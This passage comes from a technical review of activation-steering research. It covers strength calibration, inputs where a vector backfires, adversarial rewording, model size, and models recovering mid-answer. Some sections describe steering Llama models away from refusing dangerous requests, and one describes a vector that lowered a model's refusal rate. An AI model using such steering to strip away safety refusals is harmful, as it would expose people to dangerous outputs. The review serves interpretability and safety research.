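The push ruins model A's text and leaves model B's unchanged. A researcher who tries every length from 1 to 20 will find one that works for A but none that works for B, and may conclude that B is hard to steer. Measuring steerability as a slope has the same problem. If the log odds of the behaviour rise by 4 per unit of relative strength in both models, they rise by 0.4 per unit of length in A and by 0.04 in B, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from the scale of the activations.

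Setting the same relative strength removes this difference in scale, but not the other differences between models and layers that the calibration experiments found.

Most benchmarks therefore search for a good strength, and the result depends on how they search. If one concept works only at a strength of 2 and another only at 4, a method limited to one strength can succeed on only one of them, while a method that can adjust the strength for each concept can succeed on both. Yang and colleagues tried a different grid of strengths for each method, such as 0.2 to 5 for difference-of-means vectors, and used the best single value for all concepts when they compared methods at one setting. Wu and colleagues chose among 14 strengths for each concept, using five instructions to select the strength and another five to score it. They also multiplied each strength by the highest activation recorded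 for that concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, and they present tuning each feature separately as an improvement. But according to the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues also chose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's higher scores must therefore have other causes, such as better labels or the selection of features. More careful tuning may also have helped, because they tested 20 strengths on 20 instructions per feature. Wu and colleagues chose among 14 strengths using only five answers for each, which makes the choice noisy, and a wrong choice hurts a method most when its usable range is narrow.

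Searching over many settings can also inflate a method's score if researchers pick the best setting and report its score on the same test questions, because that setting may have scored best partly by luck. Wu and colleagues avoided this by choosing settings on one part of the instructions and scoring on the other. Yang and colleagues chose each method's steering strength on the full set of English test prompts, and they acknowledge that this may make their results somewhat optimistic.

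Another approach is to compare methods at equal coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte searched for the strength at which a judge model's coherence score reached a chosen level, then compared how strongly each method's answers expressed a personality trait. At a coherence of 80 out of 100, difference-of-means steering in Qwen 2.5 7B had a trait score of 74.8, slightly above the 71.6 for prompting. When they required steered answers to be as coherent as prompted ones, the steering score fell to 34.8.

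The coherence level at which two vectors are compared can also reverse their ranking. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector whose strength varied from token to token beat one with a fixed strength 96.8 to 89.0 at a coherence of 80, but lost 45.0 to 50.1 at the coherence level of prompting. The two vectors were also trained differently, so the reversal can't be attributed to variable strength in particular. Still, it shows that a full curve of behaviour against damage is more informative than a single point.

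*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) applies a similar idea to side effects. It finds how strongly each behaviour can be steered before the text degrades, then measures side effects as slopes within that range. It counts a vector as valid only if it significantly shifts its target behaviour in the intended direction. Otherwise, a vector that failed to change anything would look safe.

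### *Steering off Course*

Most steering studies test only a few models, so a method's success may depend on which models were chosen. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on a much wider range of models, one on 10 and the other two on up to 36. The models came from 14 families and had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

DoLa, function vectors and task vectors all differ from adding a behaviour vector. DoLa compares the last layer's token probabilities with those read from an earlier layer and favours tokens that gained probability in between, without adding any vector. This is supposed to make answers more factual. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on examples of a task, such as finding antonyms. The user adds it to the residual stream, so this method is the closest of the three to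 ordinary steering. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the model's activation at one layer instead of adding to it.

DoLa clearly helped the first Llama model and Pythia on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but most of the other models improved little or got worse. Part of the original gain also came from adding up scores that were not proper log probabilities, which can favour answers of a certain length. On one measure, the 7-billion-parameter Llama was reported to improve from 0.41 to 0.64, but with the corrected calculation it reached only 0.52.

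For the other two methods, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities. They compared the steered model's accuracy with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five worked examples. The table shows the share of model and task combinations in which steering reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Fraction reached | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after a search | Task vector |
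|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The search varied the number of attention heads and the multiplier, which ranged from 0.5 to 64 because a function vector can be short compared with the residual stream. Both columns for function vectors use the best layer. After the search, function vectors came close to the five-example accuracy in about half of the combinations. They rarely seemed to work with default settings, so much of the apparent failure was due to the settings.

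For a model with 32 layers, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues search up to 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 settings and report the best score on 50 test words. Choosing the best of so many scores should inflate the result by luck, yet many combinations still failed. They looked for a cause in the models' architecture and training but found no clear pattern. It is uncertain how far this unreliability extends to ordinary steering vectors, because a function vector has to produce one exact word, while many different outputs would count as success for a cheerfulness vector.

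### What two models need to be comparable

A claim that one model is easier to steer than another needs at least the following information for both:

- The exact model version, the layer and the token positions where the researchers added the vector.
- The texts and method they used to build the vector, and its length after any rescaling.
- The typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so that readers can calculate the relative strength.
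- All the strengths they tried, the rule for choosing among them, and whether they chose on the same inputs that they used for the final score.
- The behaviour score at each strength, including zero, with its spread across inputs and the result of a simple prompt on the same questions.
- The change in the answer probabilities as well as in free text, with the sampling settings, the judge model and its instructions.
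- Fluency and general ability at the same strengths, and the amount of damage at which they no longer count steering as a success.

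## Why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Steering can raise the average score for a behaviour while lowering the score on many individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured how often this happens with contrastive activation addition. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about personas. For each dataset, they built the vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%.

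They calculated the steerability slope separately for each question. A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning that a larger α makes the intended answer less likely. Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. Almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable in many datasets according to the main text, or in several datasets according to a figure caption.

If a vector has no consistent effect, small random changes will make about half of the slopes negative, so a share of almost half doesn't necessarily mean that the vector strongly reverses the behaviour. But some datasets, such as one about myopia, had two separate clusters of slopes. In some of these, one cluster was below zero, so the vector consistently had the opposite of its intended effect on one group of questions.

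### A positive average that hides reversals

The wording of the answers explains some of the reversals. In the persona datasets, the intended answer is "Yes" to some questions and "No" to others. The table shows invented slopes for two vectors, with equal numbers of each kind of question.

| Intended answer | Slope for vector A | Slope for vector B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| "No" | 0.4 | −1.0 |
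| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both vectors have an average steerability of 0.5, but vector B reduces the behaviour on half of the questions. Its slopes are 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 on one half and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on the other, so it mostly makes the model say "Yes" and only slightly promotes the behaviour.

Tan and colleagues call this pattern steerability bias. They found it for "Yes" and "No" and for the letters "A" and "B", even though each option was the intended answer equally often in the training data. Steering generally worked better when the intended answer was "Yes". Neither letter had a similar general advantage. The corrigibility vector worked better towards "B", while the self-awareness vector worked better towards "A".

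Balancing the training data removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No" from the vector, but the model can still respond to the vector differently in the two formats. Correcting the model's general preference for one answer does not help either, because that changes the starting logits but not how quickly they change with steering strength. The answer format accounted for a large part of the variation in the vector's effect between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

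### Agreement among the training examples

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looks for properties of the training data that predict whether steering succeeds. It tests 36 of the persona and behaviour datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. It counts an input as anti-steerable if adding the vector at α = 1 lowers the logit difference. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

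The researchers compared the steering vector with the activation difference of each training pair. In the datasets where steering worked best, most of these differences pointed in roughly the same direction as the vector. In those where it worked worst, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to the vector. Higher average cosine similarity between the differences and the vector predicted both a larger steering effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

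A steering vector made by averaging activation differences can push some inputs the wrong way if those differences point in different directions, but not if they vary only in length. Suppose each input responds to the part of the steering vector that lies along its own activation difference. If all the differences point the same way, so does their average, and it moves every input correctly, even if some differences are six times as long as others.

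But suppose the difference is (2, 0) for 70% of the inputs and (−1, 1) for the other 30%. The average is

0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (−1, 1) = (1.1, 0.3)

The cosine between this vector and the difference is 0.96 for the first group and −0.50 for the second, so steering has the opposite of its intended effect on the second group, which makes up 30% of the inputs.

More training data would not make the same vector work on every input. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from different samples of 200 to 500 activations had cosine similarities above 0.99. Noise in the average is no longer a problem at that sample size, but the differences between inputs remain.

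Steering also tended to work better on datasets where activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two groups' averages and rescaled it so that the average with the behaviour was at 1 and the average without it was at −1. The activations formed two tight clusters in easily steered datasets and overlapped in the others.

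The discriminability index d′ measures this separation as the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation. If the averages are 2 apart and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and about 2% of the activations are on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and 31% of the activations are on the wrong side.

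Changing the prompts used to build the vector made less difference. Braun and colleagues tried seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and an answer already in the text. The cosine similarity between the resulting vectors was as low as 0.07, but all seven formats worked about equally well on average. Ye and colleagues found much larger differences between vectors from different sources when they scored free text, so Braun and colleagues' result may depend on their multiple-choice test.

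Braun (2025) expands this work into a thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun argues that steering is unreliable because adding a vector moves every activation in the same direction by the same amount, which can't reproduce a behaviour that the model represents in a more complicated way. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but comes from a single model.

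### Two findings about separation

A later study found the same relationship in more models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = ‖v‖² / (variance with the behaviour + variance without it)

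Here v is the difference-of-means vector, and each variance is summed over all coordinates of the activations. The correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76 overall, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.82 for individual models, and was 0.74 after the researchers controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

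To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The ratio closely tracked the cosine similarity between the difference-of-means vector and that direction (rank correlation 0.91), but was only weakly related to the number of other active features. A low ratio may therefore mean that the vector points in the wrong direction.

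Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that their evidence is correlational. Part of the correlation may come from the vector's length. If v is not rescaled, a longer v raises both the ratio and the slope, because each unit of α shifts the activations further.

Bas and Novak, by contrast, found almost no correlation between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). With 50 data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between this result and 0.76. But the two studies measured different things:

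| | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Squared difference divided by the variance | Size of the difference |
| Steering success | Change in the logit difference per unit of α | Average trait score from a judge model |
| Task | Multiple choice | Free text |
| Models and layers | Six models, many layers | One model, one layer |

Dividing by the variance can reverse the ranking of two behaviours. Suppose behaviour A has a difference of length 10 and a variance of 400 in each group, while behaviour B has a difference of length 4 and a variance of 4 in each group. A has the larger difference, but its ratio of squared difference to summed variances is 100 / 800, or 0.125, compared with 16 / 8, or 2, for B.

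The measures of success differ just as much. A behaviour can have a steep slope without appearing in the written answers, and a trait score also falls when strong steering ruins the text.

The two results are therefore compatible. A signal-to-noise ratio helps predict multiple-choice steerability, but no comparable evidence shows that it predicts the quality of written answers. Bas and Novak suggest that more sophisticated measures than theirs might work better.

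### Directions with high curvature

Some directions may be unreliable because the model is too sensitive to them. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It defines the loss for each behaviour as the negative logarithm of the probability of a chosen first word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, so a lower loss means more successful steering.

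For a small step of length s along a direction e, the loss changes approximately as follows:

loss(v + se) ≈ loss(v) + slope × s + ½ × curvature × s²

The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the steering vector, and it describes how the loss curves in every direction. Azizi and colleagues call the directions with the highest curvature sharp and those with the lowest curvature flat. They estimated both from 12 prompts and treated the top 15 directions as the sharp ones.

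The next table applies the formula to two invented inputs. In both, the loss initially falls by 1 per unit of s, but the curvature differs.

| Step length s | Change in loss with curvature 0.1 | Change in loss with curvature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.95 | +1 |
| 2 | −1.8 | +6 |

A step of 1 helps with the first input and hurts with the second. If the curvature is positive, a long enough step in either direction along the same line raises the loss. This is one reason the same vector could help on some inputs and backfire on others, although the formula is accurate only for small steps. Azizi and colleagues give a related explanation, which is that along sharp directions the later layers turn small changes into large changes in the logits, and these vary erratically between inputs.

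The experiments covered four behaviours (positive sentiment, correcting misconceptions, responding respectfully to provocation and refusing harmful requests) at three layers of each model, for a total of 36 conditions. Steering with only the sharp part of a difference-of-means vector produced anti-steer rates between 53% and 100%, and the range is the same without the refusal task.

These rates can overstate how often steering backfires, because the paper counts an input as anti-steered whenever an opposing first word is more probable than the target. For example, if steering raises the target's probability from 10% to 20% and lowers the opposing word's from 30% to 25%, the input still counts as anti-steered. Random directions also had rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and eight of the nine rates for sentiment are within that range. The evidence of anti-steering is stronger for correcting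 misconceptions in Llama, where the rates were 99% to 100%.

Removing the sharp part gives better evidence. It made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector's cosine with the original stayed above 0.97. Yet the cleaned vector did better in all 25 tests with written answers. For one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. In Qwen, the original vector for refusing harmful requests lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%.

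Azizi and colleagues tried reversing the vector's sign for correcting misconceptions, which would be an easy fix if the vector worked backwards on average. The cleaned vector still beat the reversed one in eight of ten conditions.

Removing the sharp part may help partly because it makes the steering gentler. In Llama, removing it reduced the difference between the steered and unsteered token probabilities by a factor of three to four. Lowering α with the original vector would also reduce this difference, so a fair comparison of the two directions has to use the best α for each.

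Removing too many directions can also hurt performance. On misconceptions in Llama, performance was best with five directions removed and worse with 25. The model's sensitivity to a direction can be useful or harmful, and curvature alone does not show which.

### Rewording and typing errors

A vector that works on one version of a question may fail when the question is reworded. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) tested this with three automatic methods, which replace words with synonyms, alter individual characters, or mask words and fill in new ones. The tests covered five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, six personas, and four kinds of steering, including difference-of-means vectors.

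The table shows how often difference-of-means steering still moved the answer in the intended direction. It covers questions where the steered model originally gave the intended answer a probability above 30%.

| Model | Persona | Original questions | Edited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Conscientiousness | 97% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Following a religion | 81% | 54% |
| Qwen3 14B | Conscientiousness | 90% | 41% |
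| Qwen3 14B | Following a religion | 53% | 48% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Conscientiousness | 49% | 50% |

Most of these rates fell to about half, as we would expect if the vector no longer had a consistent effect. Rates already near half had little room to fall. The largest drop was from 74% to 10%, for a vector along the main direction of variation in Qwen3 14B. That vector worked backwards on most of the edited questions.

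These figures describe worst cases, because the editing methods searched for changes that made the intended answer as unlikely as possible while keeping the question's meaning similar. The figures do not show how often an ordinary typing error breaks steering. In the same experiments, the probability of the intended answer typically fell from between 70% and 90% to about 25% or less. Part of this drop may have occurred because the edits changed the answer the model would give without steering. The paper reports the unsteered probability only for the original questions, so we cannot tell how much of the drop came from weaker steering.

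The rates in the table are more informative because Le and Le define them by comparing steered and unsteered answers to the same question. They also found that the steering effect weakened on most questions, but they counted any reduction, however small. Some of these rates for the 30-billion-parameter model were close to 50%, which random variation could produce.

Building the vectors from edited questions partly restored the effect in the medium and large models for two of the four methods, including difference-of-means steering. This suggests that the original vectors depended partly on the wording of the training questions. The edits also changed the layer chosen by an automatic selection method, sometimes by more than ten layers, so users may need to recheck the layer when the inputs change.

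Tan and colleagues tested a larger but more natural change by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts generally still worked with the new ones, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts. This limits their usefulness, because people often use steering to produce behaviour the model would not otherwise show.

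### Varying the strength from token to token

A fixed strength works poorly when inputs need different amounts of steering. A method that adjusts the strength for each input could handle both Eiffel Tower prompts, which needed different coefficients.

Even within one answer, prompting appears to act strongly on some tokens and barely on others. To measure this, Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write an answer with an instruction to be sycophantic, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. At every token, they subtracted the activations without the instruction from those with it.

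Their method calculates the strength at each token from the activation h:

strength = α × max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets the vector w, the number b and the steering vector. The strength is zero wherever w · h + b is negative. The user still chooses α, which scales the whole intervention.

To compare this with a fixed strength, Heyman and Vandeputte trained both kinds of intervention to reproduce the effect of prompting on the activations. These are the average scores for three personality traits when the answers were as coherent as prompted ones:

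| Model | Fixed, one layer | Token-specific, one layer | Fixed, all layers | Token-specific, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.4 | 66.8 | 95.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 |

Varying the strength raised the score by 9 to 25 points with steering at one layer, but the difference was small and not always positive with steering at all layers.

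The model may partly correct steering that is badly distributed across tokens. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the activations at that layer were further from those produced by prompting than they were without steering, but the activations in later layers were closer. The later layers apparently moved some of the effect to the tokens where prompting would have put it, or undid the part that did not match prompting.

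Variable strength made a larger difference for formatting instructions. At α = 1, one kind of token-specific vector raised the share of answers in the requested format from 10.6% to 54.9% in Gemma 2 2B, while the corresponding fixed vector reached 10.7%. This comparison is less fair because the researchers did not tune α for either method. For several types of instruction, their training hardly reduced the gap between steered and prompted activations, and they suspect that these instructions need more than one direction.

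### Strength that depends on the context

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep an existing steering vector v and train only its strength. At each layer and token, the intervention is

h ← h + (c · h + b)v

Each layer has its own vector c and number b, which training adjusts to make the desired answers to ten example prompts more likely. Unlike in Heyman and Vandeputte's version, the strength can be negative, so the method can push in opposite directions at different tokens. In one demonstration, it made one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative.

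Dynamic scaling, which Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, introduced, is designed to leave text alone when it doesn't need steering. At each layer, the researchers train a classifier to distinguish unwanted text, such as toxic comments, from neutral text. The classifier outputs a number g between 0 and 1 for each token. For an ordinary steering vector, the intervention becomes

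h ← h + gαv

If α = 4, a token with g = 0.9 receives a strength of 3.6 and one with g = 0.05 receives 0.2. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that varying the strength by token balances reducing toxicity and preserving the model's abilities better than uniform steering does.

Hsu and colleagues compared both approaches against a fixed strength on 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and positive sentiment. They chose the fixed strength by trying a range of values on the example prompts. The table shows average accuracy with difference-of-means vectors.

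| Model | Tuned fixed strength | Dynamic scaling | Contextual strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.0% | 67.7% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% |

Dynamic scaling did about as well as a fixed strength. This is consistent with the toxicity results, because dynamic scaling helps mainly by avoiding unnecessary steering, and every prompt in these tests called for the target behaviour.

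Contextual strength helped most on complex tasks. With another kind of steering vector, it raised average accuracy from 42% to 76% on arithmetic and from 43% to 65% on translation. It barely changed the score for positive sentiment (86.0% and 87.5%) and lowered the score for overly complex vocabulary from 81.8% to 77.0%. Each figure averages four models with only 50 test prompts per task, so small differences mean little.

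In this comparison, the contextual method could also vary the strength by layer, while the fixed strength was the same for all layers. Some of the gain may therefore come from adjusting the strength to each layer rather than to the context.

### What variable strength can repair

How much a variable strength helps depends on why a fixed strength fails. The table compares a fixed strength of 3 with two idealized methods that always choose the best available strength.

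| Input | Fixed strength of 3 | Best strength of zero or more | Best strength of either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a strength of 6 | Too weak | Works | Works |
| Breaks down above 2 | Damages the text | Works at 2 or less | Works at 2 or less |
| Needs no steering | Changes it unnecessarily | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Responds in the wrong direction | Makes it worse | Leaves it alone | Works with a negative strength |
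| Does not respond to the vector | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Neither dynamic scaling nor Heyman and Vandeputte's method can reverse the vector for an anti-steerable input, but both can avoid harm by reducing the strength to nearly zero. The contextual method can reverse it if the activations contain enough information to identify such inputs. Finlayson and colleagues' adaptive method, which uses basins to set the strength, also changes only how far an activation moves along a given direction.

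These methods all change the strength of v but not its direction, so they can move the activation at the steered layer only along v. If the behaviour depends on a direction at right angles to v, a small push along v won't directly produce it. If v mixes the behaviour with a preference for "Yes", changing the strength scales both.

The contextual method can work surprisingly well even with an unsuitable vector. When Hsu and colleagues replaced Qwen's steering vectors with random directions, accuracy was 32.0% with a fixed strength and 72.4% with contextual strength. With a vector built for the task, accuracy was 65.1% and 86.5%, respectively.

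Training the strength can therefore do more than adjust the amount of steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, it means training about 131,000 numbers, whereas a fixed strength is one number. The pattern of pushes across tokens and layers can carry information that later layers use, even if each push has an arbitrary direction. Contextual strength partly compensates for a poor direction in this way, but a suitable direction still gave better average results in all four models.

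## Whether larger models resist steering more

Studies disagree about whether larger models are harder to steer. One found that contrastive activation addition had less effect in larger Llama 2 models, while another found larger Llama models easier to steer. The two studies used such different methods that neither result can be attributed to size alone.

### Opposite results from Llama models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards and away from refusing dangerous requests. They built a vector at every layer, added it at one layer at a time, and measured how much it changed the probability of the intended multiple-choice answer. The best layer was about 40% of the way through each model. The effect at that layer shrank with size, and they fitted it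 with

peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × exp(−0.42 × parameters in billions)

If the effect is a change in probability, this gives about 21 percentage points for the smallest model, 9 for the middle one and 8 for the largest. Almost all of the drop occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit three decreasing values very closely whatever the true relationship is, so the fit is poor evidence about still larger models. The fitted curve also levels off at 8 percentage points rather than falling to zero.

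Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows the steered layer. Their results don't fit this explanation well. When steering is applied at 40% of the depth, about 19 layers remain in the 7-billion-parameter model, 24 in the 13-billion and 48 in the 70-billion. If the remaining layers were the main cause, the steering effect should drop most between the two larger models.

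The drop could also come from the measurement. Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the average length of the activation differences in that model, not to the length of the residual stream, so the relative strength may have varied between models. If the larger models already refused more often, the same shift in logits would change their answer probabilities less. In all three models, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it, which Ali and colleagues attribute to safety training having already pushed the models towards refusing.

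By contrast, the preprint abstract of *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) states that newer, larger models are more steerable. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* quotes the researchers saying the same. The study covers 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and people who love a particular place. *Science* published it in February 2026, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities*.

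| | Ali and colleagues | Beaglehole and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters | Three Llama models, including Llama 3.1 8B |
| Target | Refusal | 512 concepts |
| Vector | Difference of means | Direction learned by a classifier |
| Layers steered | One at a time | Nearly all at once |
| Strength | One fixed vector length per layer | Several, counting the best result |
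| Score | Change in the probability of an answer | Share of concepts that a judge model finds in the text |

The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of layers and strengths. Steering only one layer may be less effective in a model with 80 layers than in one with 32. Steering nearly every layer avoids this problem, and trying several strengths compensates for differences in the norm of the residual stream. Ali and colleagues propose testing stronger vectors and several layers at once next. Refusal may also be a special case, since developers train chat models extensively to refuse. And "newer and larger" combines two changes, so better training could make a model easier to steer even if size made it harder.

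### How much depends on the vector

A small model's low score may also be due to a poor steering vector. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, repeated the 512-concept test on Llama 3.1 8B with the original scoring procedure. The original method, which takes activations from one fixed formatting token at the end of the prompt, succeeded on 49.3% of the concepts.

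The choice among four such tokens greatly affected the success rate. Steering succeeded on 74.5% of the fears with the marker that opens the header of the model's turn, but on only 10.3% with the marker that closes it. For moods, the closing marker was better, with 99.0% against 72.5%. Davarmanesh and colleagues then chose a token separately at each layer, taking the one with the highest attention to the sentence that introduces the concept. This raised the overall success rate to 78.2%.

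They also trained the classifier with labels based on how strongly the chosen token attended to that introductory sentence, rather than labelling every prompt as having the concept or not. An instruction to act like someone afraid of snakes has a large effect on the answer to a question about fears and little effect on the answer to a question about the colour of the sky, so the two prompts should not get the same label. With both changes and a new way of selecting layers, about 95% of the concepts were steerable.

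An 8-billion-parameter model already scores 95% on this benchmark, so a larger model can score at most 5 points higher. The advantage of larger models in the original study could therefore come partly from an extraction method that worked better on them than on smaller models. A harder benchmark might still show a difference between larger and smaller models.

The same study found that the most useful layers to steer differ with model size. In a test of 25 concepts, steering all layers worked best for Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama 3.3 70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, though steering roughly half of them worked about as well. Comparing models by steering the same number of layers or the same relative depth in each may therefore favour one of them.

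Raw values of the steering strength α can't settle whether larger models resist steering more, because they also depend on how the steering vector was derived. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that, in two small models, vectors from probes needed an α about 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors did for comparable effects.

Other comparisons don't show a consistent trend with size. Hsu and colleagues got almost the same average accuracy from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with a tuned fixed strength. Wu, Zhao and Chen found that the apparent advantage of larger Qwen3 models disappeared when they calibrated the strength. *Mind the Coherence Gap* describes consistent patterns in an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that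 steering vectors taken from smaller models can control larger ones, so a larger model does not necessarily need its own vector.

*Do No Harm*, a study of moral dilemmas, found that Llama 3.3 was much more resistant than Llama 3.1 to steering with features for concepts such as fairness and empathy. Llama 3.3 was also more confident in its answers, which alone could make them harder to change. The two models may have differed in size as well as version, because the study used Goodfire's features, and Goodfire published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

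### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A different kind of resistance begins after steering has pulled the text off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (ICML 2026), Alex McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, which still contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics. It did this while the researchers were still adding the vector. They call such a recovery endogenous steering resistance.

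To measure it, they used 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet, and steered each answer with an unrelated SAE feature. They excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers to each question. Where the features had labels, they also dropped the more abstract half, because a drift towards Hawaiian tourism is easier to recognize than a drift towards diplomacy.

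A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, for instance with "wait, that's not right". It graded each attempt from 0 to 100 on how well it answered the question and avoided the steered topic. An answer counted as a successful recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first, by any margin.

The researchers set the strength separately for each feature, searching for the value at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. These are the results for the five models:

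| Model | Steered layer | Layers after it | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 of 80 | 47 | 3.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 24 | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 16 | Under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 13 | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | 10 | Under 1% |

When steered, Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The other models started over in at most 1.2% of their answers. Without steering, no model started over in 7,892 answers. Four other judge models, from four companies, also ranked Llama 3.3 70B first. Steering it with vectors made from Wikipedia articles produced a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on SAE features.

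The comparison between models is weaker evidence about size. Only one of the five models is large, and it also differs from the others in training and architecture. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 33 for that model after finding that it gave clearer recoveries, although its SAE came from layer 50. Layer 33 is relatively early, so there are more layers after it that can change the vector's effect. For Gemma 2 27B, they also tested two layers and kept the one with more recoveries.

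Because the experiment adjusts the steering strength until each model has the same poor first score, differences in how often the models recover can't be explained by larger models needing a stronger push. Suppose steering derails the 70-billion-parameter model at a relative strength of 0.3 and the 8-billion-parameter model at 0.6. The larger model would be easier to derail, but it could still recover more often.

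The measure also misses silent recoveries, where the text drifts back to the question without comment. The researchers tried a second judge to detect these gradual shifts, but it flagged recoveries that hadn't happened. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that the judge had rated 8 or more, so the researchers did not use it. Because silent recoveries are not counted, smaller models may recover more often than the table suggests.

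This kind of recovery begins after steering has visibly changed the text, so it does not explain why weak steering has no visible effect. It happened mostly in a narrow range just below the calibrated strength. At higher strengths, the output broke down into repetition. Recovery could still raise the strength needed to keep a whole answer on the steered topic, but only slightly, since it happened at a rate of 3.8%.

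### What produces the recovery

McKenzie and colleagues made restarts much more common by telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B started over in 31.7% of its answers and recovered in 14.8%. Restarts succeeded about half the time, as they did without the instruction. Training Llama 3.1 8B on written examples of self-correction also made restarts more common without raising their success rate.

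The researchers also looked for features involved in the recovery. They compared the model's activations on correct question-answer pairs with those on shuffled pairs, which gave 26 features. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8% of answers, a fall of 27%. Removing random features of similar activity raised the rate to 4.2%, a change within the margin of error.

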